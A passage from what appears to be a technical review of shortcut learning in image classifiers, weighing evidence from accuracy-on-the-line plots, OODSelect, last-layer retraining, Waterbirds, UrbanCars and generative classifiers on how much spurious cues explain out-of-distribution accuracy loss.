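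Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues claimed in 2018 that raising shape bias makes networks more robust to corruptions, because a network they trained on repainted photographs was more robust. But that training both increased the network's preference for shape and exposed it to unusual surfaces. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* Gavrikov and Keuper report that Mummadi's team altered training images in a way that raised shape bias without improving robustness to corruptions, so a stronger preference for shape isn't enough to produce the benefit. Nor is it necessary for better accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs, and it generally did better than the baseline network even though both had a shape bias of 0.21.

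### Backgrounds and adversarial training

A better-matched comparison uses one test that changes the suspected cue and another that leaves it alone. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) made such a comparison in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They found that adversarially trained networks rely on backgrounds more than ordinary networks do. As expected if background is acting as a shortcut, the adversarially trained networks also lose more accuracy than ordinary ones on ObjectNet, which breaks the link between object and background, but not on ImageNet-C, which keeps it.

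ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so adversarially trained networks might just be worse at recognizing objects from unusual angles. ImageNet-C may also overstate their robustness. According to Gavrikov and Keuper, most of its corruptions mainly affect fine patterns, which adversarially trained networks hardly use, so an advantage there could hide a loss from something else. Photographs of the same objects at the same angles in expected and unexpected rooms would give clearer evidence than two test sets that differ in so many ways.

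### Accuracy on the line

Much of the recent argument over shortcuts has been about a pattern that involves no measure of reliance on them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) plot many models' in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy. On many test sets, the points lie close to a rising line, which means that although the models lose accuracy out of distribution, those that are more accurate in distribution remain more accurate under the shift.

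The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The pattern is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + c,$$

with the same $m$ and $c$ for all the models. The probit scale stretches differences near 100%. Going from 97% to 98% covers about seven times the distance of going from 57% to 58%, which makes some sense because it removes a third of the remaining errors.

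Effective robustness is how far a model lies above this line. If $\beta$ is the curve fitted to ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy get 65% out of distribution. A new model with the same ID accuracy that gets 70% out of distribution has an effective robustness of 5 points. Because this measure compares models at the same ID accuracy, the shape-biased network above does not score higher just because its lower ID accuracy made its drop smaller.

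Many researchers took the rising line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If models improved on the familiar cameras by relying more on the clearing, they should get worse at the new cameras, and the line should fall. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in a large study of networks fine-tuned on many datasets. They found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but no falling lines. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reported that methods designed to avoid shortcuts rarely beat ordinary training, which also counted against the shortcut explanation.

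### A shortcut that every model uses

A rising line does not prove that shortcuts are harmless, as a small calculation shows. The calculation uses the same invented shares of 0.95 and 0.50, and assumes that accuracy on each kind of image is the same in and out of distribution, so that the shortcut causes the entire drop.

| Model | Agreeing images | Conflict images | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
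| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 87% | 50% | 85.15% | 68.50% | 16.65 points |
| B | 97% | 60% | 95.15% | 78.50% | 16.65 points |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80.00% | 80.00% | 0 points |

Models A and B lie on a rising line, as does any other model with a 37-point gap between agreeing and conflict images. B recognises animals better than A and relies on the background just as much. Shortcuts cause all of the lost accuracy in such models, but someone who tested only these would see a perfect line and might conclude that shortcuts do no harm.

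Model C ignores the background and has the lowest ID accuracy of the three but the highest OOD accuracy. It would break the pattern, but only if someone had trained it and included it in the plot. Models A and B both have an effective robustness of zero because the baseline already includes the accuracy lost to the shortcut, so this measure doesn't reveal their reliance on the shortcut.

The line of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy slopes downward only if models differ more in their reliance on the shortcut than in skill. Suppose one model scores $x$ points higher than another on agreeing images and $y$ points lower on conflict images. Its ID accuracy differs by $0.95x - 0.05y$ and its OOD accuracy by $0.5x - 0.5y$. The first is positive and the second negative only if $y$ is between $x$ and $19x$. For example, a model that scores 99% on agreeing images and 40% on conflict images beats model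 B by 0.9 points in distribution and trails it by 9 points out of distribution. Once a model is good, relying on the shortcut can add only a little ID accuracy, whereas an old network and a modern one may differ by 20 points for other reasons. Differences in skill will therefore usually outweigh differences in reliance in a plot that includes both.

Different models could plausibly rely on the same shortcuts. All four networks that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first tested relied more on texture than on shape, and the bird feeders that caused errors in one of Neuhaus and colleagues' networks also caused errors in others. But the rising line doesn't support the shortcut explanation either. The plot would look the same if every photograph at the new site were slightly out of focus and this lowered each model's accuracy by 16.65 points.

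### Lines that fall

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that researchers missed cases where accuracy out of distribution falls as accuracy in distribution rises because of the models they chose. Their main example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, in which the classifier must detect tumours. They started with ten copies of a convolutional network that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They then retrained only the last layer of each copy, from ten new starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

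Among classifiers built on the same copy, longer training usually raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracy was so narrow that Teney and colleagues had to enlarge some plots to see this. To widen it, they trained 24 last layers at a time with an extra penalty for relying on the same features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla g_i(x)\cdot\nabla g_j(x).$$

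Here $\nabla g_i(x)$ lists how strongly each feature of image $x$ affects the top score of classifier $i$, and the product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features. The resulting classifiers varied much more. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose and then fell.

They then plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, from all ten copies together. The falling pattern became a vertical line, like one that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The classifiers and test images had not changed, so the choice of which models to plot was enough to hide the trade-off.

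A simple regression with invented numbers illustrates how one extra cue can produce such a trade-off, which Teney and colleagues prove in a more general form. The target is $y = x + e$, where $x$ is the core feature and $e$ is noise with variance 1. The spurious feature is $s = y + \alpha\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance 1. In training $\alpha$ is 0.5, so $s$ is very informative, and the best prediction is $x + 0.8(s - x)$. Using $s$ cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. If $\alpha$ rises to 2 in the test data, the same rule has an error of 2.6, while a rule that uses only $x$ still has an error of 1. The error rises because $s$ becomes noisier, even though it remains positively correlated with the target. If $\alpha$ rose only to 1.2, using $s$ would still help slightly, which is why the theorem requires a large enough change.

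Teney and colleagues found falling patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, two of which contain images. On Waterbirds, ID accuracy traded off against worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst. Waterbirds has a background shortcut by design, so this result confirms that a known shortcut can produce a falling pattern but is weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary photographs. On yearbook portraits from different periods, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models.

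The Camelyon17 result is more interesting because nobody planted a shortcut there. Still, Teney and colleagues don't identify the feature that longer training favours. They set out to refute the claim that out-of-distribution accuracy never falls as in-distribution accuracy rises in real data, and they did, but they say it is difficult to estimate how often this decline occurs.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

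Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the rising line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that most popular test sets don't contain the kind of change they are supposed to test for. They derive conditions under which a new test set reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

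Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the positive images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing it on X-rays from another hospital would not expose the problem if most positive images there also show a tube. Salaudeen and Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper, want researchers to prefer test sets without "accuracy on the line" (a strong correlation between models' accuracy in and out of distribution) and to stop averaging results over datasets.

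The argument that popular test sets contain no harmful change in spurious correlations defends the view that shortcut learning is dangerous, but it weakens the case that shortcut learning explains the measured loss of accuracy. To the extent that the argument is right, the drop in accuracy on those test sets must have a cause other than shortcuts.

Whether it succeeds depends on the models. In the invented example, the link between background and animal weakens enough to lower accuracy by 16.65 points, yet the line through A and B still fits perfectly. The line disappears when models like C are added. So a rising line among existing models can mean either that the test set contains no harmful shift or that all the models still rely on the shortcut. The absence of a rising line isn't a reliable sign of a good test either. Wenzel and colleagues' flat lines came from changes so severe that no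 model did well, and such a test can't distinguish models that use the shortcut from models that don't.

### Searching for images where better models do worse

A rising line for a whole test set can also hide a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts:

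1. Train many models on the ID data. They trained between about 700 and 4,200 per dataset, from AlexNet to vision transformers for images.
2. Record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD images it classifies correctly.
3. Fix the number of images to select, $S$, and look for the $S$ images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models.
4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

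There are far too many possible subsets to try them all in step 3. OODSelect therefore gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The first part is the correlation, with both accuracies on the probit scale, and the second keeps the total weight near $S$.

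Salaudeen and colleagues compared the selected images with random subsets of the same size and with the images that models misclassified most often. They used the random subsets to check whether small samples alone could reverse the slope of the line, and the misclassified images to check whether the method merely finds hard photographs or wrong labels.

The table gives results for three datasets. The camera-trap models were trained on three locations from Terra Incognita and tested on a fourth. The chest X-ray models classified X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the test X-rays came from a collection not used in training. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the sketches were held out for testing. On the full OOD sets, the correlations were 0.89 for camera traps, 0.85 for chest X-rays and 0.81 for PACS. The last column uses rank correlation,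 which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| Selected images | Share of OOD set | Random | Most misclassified | OODSelect | OODSelect, by rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera traps, 1,000 | 16% | 0.89 | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Camera traps, 1,500 | 25% | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Chest X-rays, 30,000 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.26 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, 55,000 | 77% | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
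| PACS, 250 | 6% | 0.79 | 0.19 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| PACS, 750 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

On 30,000 test X-rays, models with higher in-distribution accuracy almost always did worse, and neither control showed a pattern nearly as strong. The correlation was weaker but still negative when the models used for selection and for testing came from different architecture families.

The other two are less convincing. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions don't change under rank correlation, but the PACS correlation changes sign. For the 1,000 camera-trap images, the rank correlation is close to zero given its error of 0.18, so a few unusual models probably produced much of the −0.77 correlation. The result for the 1,500-image subset is more convincing.

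One might also have expected the clearest effect on PACS, since sketches remove the texture that networks are known to rely on. One possible reason for the weak result is that nearly all the models rely on texture. OODSelect can detect a shortcut only if the better models use it more than the worse ones, so it misses a shared shortcut, as the original plots did.

### How much the selected images can prove

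OODSelect searches for images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, so it is no surprise that it finds some. The pattern recurs in held-out models, so it doesn't merely reflect accidents in one group of models. But the same images were used for selection and testing. The correlation of −0.99 describes those 30,000 X-rays and can't be expected of new X-rays from the same hospital, unless someone first finds a way to recognise which of them are like the selected ones.

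The size of a subset is also easy to misread. Accuracy on a subset is an average, so images on which better models do much worse can outweigh many others on which they don't. The 55,000 X-rays with a correlation of −0.46 could consist of the 30,000 above and 25,000 on which better models do no worse, or even slightly better. The correlation therefore doesn't show that shortcuts harm performance on 77% of the X-rays.

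OODSelect also doesn't identify a cue. Salaudeen and colleagues compared the X-ray subset with the full set and found significant differences in sex, race, the presence of support devices and some diagnoses. One category of pleural disease made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Support devices are a plausible shortcut, given the chest tubes, but a difference in their frequency doesn't show that any model used them. For the camera traps, the selected images include half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rejected ones show bobcats in the middle of the frame by day. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest daylight as a possible spurious cue. Half-hidden animals are hard to recognise whatever cue a model uses, but that alone wouldn't explain why better models do worse on them.

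Class frequencies, rather than a cue in the image, could explain why models with higher ID accuracy do worse on a subset. For example, if bobcats are more common than cats in training and these models have learned to predict "bobcat" for unclear images, they would do worse on a subset made up largely of blurred cats. A basic check finds no sign of this in the X-ray subset, where 39% of the X-rays show no abnormalities, compared with 38% in the full set. The camera-trap subset would need the same check for its ten classes.

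Another result supports an explanation based on what the models learned from the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues ran vision-language models, which work like CLIP, on the same subsets without training them on the ID images. For these models the correlation was positive on every image dataset, from 0.62 to 1.00. So better classifiers don't always do worse on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove vision-language models resist shortcuts, because both sets of images may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

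These correlations don't show how many points of the accuracy drop are due to shortcuts. A correlation measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. A correlation of −0.99 could occur even if accuracy on the subset fell only from 71% to 70% as ID accuracy rose by ten points. Even a steep line would only describe differences between models and wouldn't explain the part of the drop they all share. The datasets also don't include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or the other ImageNet test sets, where researchers have measured the drop most carefully.

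Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that the rising line "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of images, while another version says it often is. The evidence fits the more cautious wording. The model with the highest ID accuracy is still usually the best choice for the test hospital as a whole, but it may be among the worst for patients in the subset, and the average accuracy would not show this.

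## Removing the shortcut and counting the accuracy that returns

Researchers can test how a network would have done without the shortcut, which comparing existing networks can't show. They break the cue's link to the label in the training images, or stop the network from using the cue, and measure how much accuracy returns on the test images. If the cue causes 15 points of a 20-point drop, roughly 15 should return, as long as the intervention removes the cue completely, changes nothing else and leaves the network with core features to use instead. In practice, each of these conditions sometimes fails.

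### Waterbirds

The usual dataset for this test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues created in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, with 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The rest are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

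The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that weights the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed only these weights:

1. They trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on the biased images in the ordinary way.
2. They discarded its last layer and froze the rest.
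3. They trained a new last layer on a small held-out set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, so the background predicted nothing.

They did the same for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the cue is gender, and blond men make up 1% of the images.

| Dataset | Last layer | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Original | 98.1% | 74.9% |
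| Waterbirds | Retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Original | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| CelebA | Retrained | 91.3% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, removing the shortcut recovered 18 of the 23.2 points between in-distribution (ID) and worst-group accuracy. ID accuracy fell by 3.9 points because the background is a useful cue in distribution. The shortcut therefore explains most of the loss, as expected in a dataset built around it.

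The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a similar network on birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the composites. The same was true even of a network that had seen no conflict images in training, which scored 94% on grey and 38.4% on the composites.

In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on the composites, hardly better than the network trained with the shortcut. The grey backgrounds could not have taught it that water goes with waterbirds. It may have learned that link from ImageNet, or the unfamiliar scenery may have caused the errors. A low worst-group accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the training set taught the network a shortcut.

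### Where the core features come from

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to find out what more elaborate methods achieve, such as group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After last-layer retraining, group DRO reached 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. Group DRO apparently weights existing features better rather than learning better ones.

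But many of those features came from pretraining. A ResNet-50 not trained on the Waterbirds training images reached 88.2% once Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to the balanced set. ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network, reached 94.3% with training on the biased images and 94.0% without it. Its pretraining data included many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that networks learn core features despite a shortcut.

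Without pretraining, fitting a new last layer gives mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues joined two small pictures into one image, with an easy digit on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the top digit perfectly predicted the label in training, networks trained from scratch got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the core feature when the lower picture showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck.

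Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports a clearer failure. He trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer on images with the shortcuts randomised raised this to only 19%, while retraining the whole network on such images raised it to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Retraining only the last layer would therefore have greatly underestimated how much accuracy was lost to the shortcuts.

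In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard core features in their later layers. A classifier that used features from all layers had significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Izmailov and colleagues found that last-layer retraining often helped little on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the chest tube is the shortcut. They suggest that the networks already weighted their features correctly, but the result would look the same if the networks had not learned good features of the disease itself.

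### Breaking the link early in training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tried to prevent networks from adopting a shortcut. They drew four shapes with four textures and trained small networks to name the shape. Under ordinary training, where texture strongly predicted shape, a small convolutional network correctly named 89.4% of shapes in distribution but only 5.6% in conflict images.

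When training began with random textures, the same kind of network scored 87.7% in distribution and 81.2% on conflict images. The drop between the two shrank from 83.8 points to 6.5, while in-distribution accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A small transformer went from 3.8% to 64.3% on conflict images when its training began with a mixture of images that emphasised structure. Degrading the images while texture still predicted the shape helped less, so breaking the link between texture and shape matters more than making the texture harder to see.

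The benefit disappeared when networks were later trained on biased data. Park and colleagues overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with a texture for each class. Networks first trained with textures that didn't predict the class classified 30.5% of conflict images correctly. After one pass through data in which texture did predict the class, they classified 4.7% correctly, and after 48 passes, 0%. If a developer breaks the link between texture and class during pretraining and then fine-tunes on biased images, the network may end up relying on the shortcut anyway.

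These experiments show that a shortcut can cause almost all of a drop in accuracy, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose the cue and made it fail on every conflict image.

### Taking texture away on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured how much accuracy returns on test sets that were not built around a single shortcut. They compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs, on the repainted photographs that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had used to raise shape bias, or on both.

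| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted photographs | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then photographs only | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Photographs, then last layer on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

The largest gain on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, cartoons and toys, was 3.8 points, which is very little if texture is the main reason networks fail on such pictures. However, none of the rows isolates the effect of removing texture bias. Training on repainted photographs alone largely removed the bias but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 15.7 points, and this general loss could have offset a larger gain on ImageNet-R. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs reduced accuracy less but left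 most of the texture bias in place.

The network that finished its training on ordinary photographs was more accurate than the standard network on all three test sets but had the same low shape bias, so a stronger preference for shape can't have produced the gain. Recovering accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a shortcut caused the loss.

### When nothing beats ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed, a testbed for methods meant to generalise to new sources, to train 45,900 networks on seven datasets, each with images from several sources. They trained each network on all sources but one and tested it on the one left out. They compared ERM with eight other methods, many of them designed to find something that stays the same across the training sources. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, is meant to find features for which the same linear classifier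 is best at every source. In principle, this rules out using a clearing as a cue if it appears with bobcats at one camera and with coyotes at another.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best competing method averaged 67.2%. On the camera-trap images, ERM scored 47.2% and the best competing method scored 49.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

One explanation is that these datasets contain no harmful shortcut, and accuracy falls for other reasons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons at all. Another is that the methods failed to remove a shortcut that was there. The cue may also still predict the label in the held-out source, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue is true of most popular test sets.

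Colored MNIST shows that the methods can fail even when a harmful shortcut is certainly present. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, but the link between colour and label changes between sources. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by accuracy on the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used accuracy on the test source instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A likely reason for the difference is that colour raises accuracy on the training sources, so choosing settings there favours networks that use it.

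The ERM baseline also involved an intervention, because on the photographic datasets it was trained on randomly cropped and recoloured images, some of them turned grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such alterations as a way of removing features, so the competing methods were compared with a network that may already have lost some of its shortcuts.

DomainBed measured accuracy but not how much the networks relied on shortcuts. Measuring that reliance would help separate the explanations. If a network trained with IRM still changes its answers when someone swaps the background, IRM has not removed the shortcut. If its answers no longer change but it is no more accurate on images from the new camera, relying on the background caused few of its errors there. Labelling the backgrounds in the test images would then show whether the link between backgrounds and animals had changed from training.

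### More than one shortcut

Removing one cue can also give misleading results when a network uses several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. Each image also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each cue matches the car in 95% of training images. The table shows how far accuracy falls below ID accuracy when one or both cues don't match the car. It compares ordinary training, which uses no cue labels, with Group DRO using labels for one cue or both.

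| Cue labels used | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Background | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Object | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Both | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

The ordinary network loses 15.3 points of accuracy when the background is misleading, 11.2 when the object is, and 69.2 when both are. Testing each cue separately and adding the losses would miss more than 40 points of the combined loss. Suppressing only the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, which Li and colleagues compare to Whac-A-Mole, where another mole pops up after each hit.

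Li and colleagues describe this as increased reliance on the other cue, but Alavi shows that reliance need not increase. In his simple linear model, each cue $j$ has a strength $s_j$ that depends on how well it predicts the label, and an image gets the right answer if

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j\ \text{agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{conflicts}} s_j > 0.$$

The sums include only the shortcuts that the intervention has not removed. Suppose the core feature has strength 1.5 and the background and object each have strength 2. An image in which only the object conflicts scores $1.5 + 2 - 2 = 1.5$ and is classified correctly. After the background is removed, it scores $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ and is misclassified, because the object has the same strength as before but the background no longer offsets it. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though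 particular groups may do worse.

He checked the prediction on a version of Waterbirds that had a watermark as a second shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised and 98.2% with both randomised. But randomising the background alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images with only a conflicting watermark, and randomising the watermark alone lowered it by 5.7 points on images with only a conflicting background.

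These figures also make it hard to say how much accuracy is lost to each shortcut, and only the combined effect is clear. Removing the background alone returns 26.9 points and removing the watermark alone returns 19.3, but removing both returns 31.7, well short of the sum.

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. When Li and colleagues laid a similar watermark over every validation photograph, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The shortcut probably did not cause the whole drop, because the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. It should have risen much more if the network had mistaken all the newly misclassified photographs for cartons. The watermark also covers part of the picture, which may explain much of the rest.

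They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on photographs altered to suppress one cue at a time. The watermark loss in the table is the accuracy lost when every photograph gets a watermark, and the carton gain is the accuracy gained on photographs of cartons. The background gap is again the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds. The final row combines all three alterations by giving each its own last layer.

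| Cue suppressed | Watermark loss | Carton gain | Background gap | Drop on ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 | 56.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 | 56.2 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 | 53.2 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 | 54.5 |
| All three | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 | 54.9 |

The Whac-A-Mole effect is much weaker here than in UrbanCars. Suppressing the watermark barely changed the background gap. Suppressing texture or background raised the carton gain from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 carton photographs, so the six-point increase represents three of them.

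The last column matters more for explaining the drop. Suppressing all three cues recovered 1.3 of the 56.2 points lost on ImageNet-R, and the most successful single intervention recovered 3. Retraining only the last layer may understate how much the shortcuts reduce accuracy, as it did with Alavi's cats and dogs, and the final row still has a background gap of 3.8 points. Even so, these results do not support the claim that the three cues cause most of the drop.

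### Classifiers that model the whole image

All these methods require either someone to name the cue or images from several sources. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes an approach that needs neither. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, and can stop learning once the grass is enough to identify the cow. A generative classifier learns how probable the image is given each label, so it has to model the cow as well. The paper uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, the model adds noise to it, removes the noise assuming each class in turn, and picks the class with the smallest error.

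The table compares them with ordinary classifiers on four image datasets, with every model trained from scratch. Shifted accuracy is measured on a new hospital for Camelyon17, on the worst region in later satellite images for FMoW, and on the worst group for the other two.

| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, ID | Generative, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
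| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

Generative classifiers improved accuracy under shift on all four image datasets, including by 12.5 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17. But on FMoW, they improved in-distribution (ID) accuracy even more, so the drop from ID to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy grew from 23.6 to 27.0 points. When OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy, generative classifiers lie on the same line as ordinary ones on Waterbirds and FMoW, so they have no effective robustness there. They lie above the line most clearly on CelebA, and may do so on Camelyon17, though the results there are noisy.

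Differences between studies of ordinary networks are another reason for caution. On Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% when trained from scratch and 74.9% with pretraining in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. The studies differed in other ways too, but better features alone can evidently raise accuracy a lot while the shortcut stays in the training data. The generative classifiers may have benefited in the same way.

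Generative classifiers don't always resist shortcuts. In a toy problem with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones, the generative method ignored the spurious feature as long as the core feature varied little within each class. When the core feature varied more, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one both in and out of distribution. Classifying an image also takes many passes through the network for every class, which requires an impractical amount of computation at present, according to the paper.

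### What would settle the matter

A decisive intervention would change only one thing in training and test the networks on natural photographs. Camera traps would suit it well because a fixed camera also records the empty scene. Researchers could cut the animals out of the training photographs and paste them onto empty scenes from randomly chosen cameras, which breaks the link between animal and background. A control group of networks would train on the same animals pasted onto other empty scenes from their original camera. Both groups would see the same cut-out edges, but only the control group could learn the background as a shortcut. The difference in their accuracy on unaltered photographs from new cameras would measure how much accuracy returns when the shortcut is removed.

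The researchers would choose all settings without looking at the new cameras. Before measuring how much accuracy returned, they would swap backgrounds on held-out photographs to confirm that the treated networks had stopped relying on the background. The edits also need checking. When Alavi had an image generator replace backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the kind of background. In another of his tests, 5% of edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird while keeping the label, and these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered.

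A third group of networks, trained with labelled photographs from the new cameras, would give a rough ceiling on the accuracy that could be recovered. If these networks still scored 8 points below ID accuracy, those 8 points would probably be due to harder photographs.

Suppose the control networks lose 21 points of accuracy at the new cameras. If the treated networks are 12 points more accurate there, the link between animals and clearings accounts for more than half of the drop, and the strong reading is right for these cameras. If they are only 2 points more accurate and no longer respond to swapped backgrounds, that link is a minor cause. Other shortcuts, such as the difference between daylight and infrared pictures, could still account for part of the remaining 19 points. To find out, the researchers would have to remove those shortcuts together with the clearing.

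## Whether vision transformers and convolutional networks fail for the same reason

Early comparisons found that vision transformers lose less accuracy out of distribution than convolutional networks. Some researchers credited self-attention, the step in which a transformer updates each patch of the image with a weighted mix of the others. If self-attention helps a network ignore shortcuts, the two architectures should differ both in how much they rely on particular cues and in how accurate they are on shifted images. But the networks in those early comparisons also differed in size, training data and training method.

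### Matching size and training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with about 86 million. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data.

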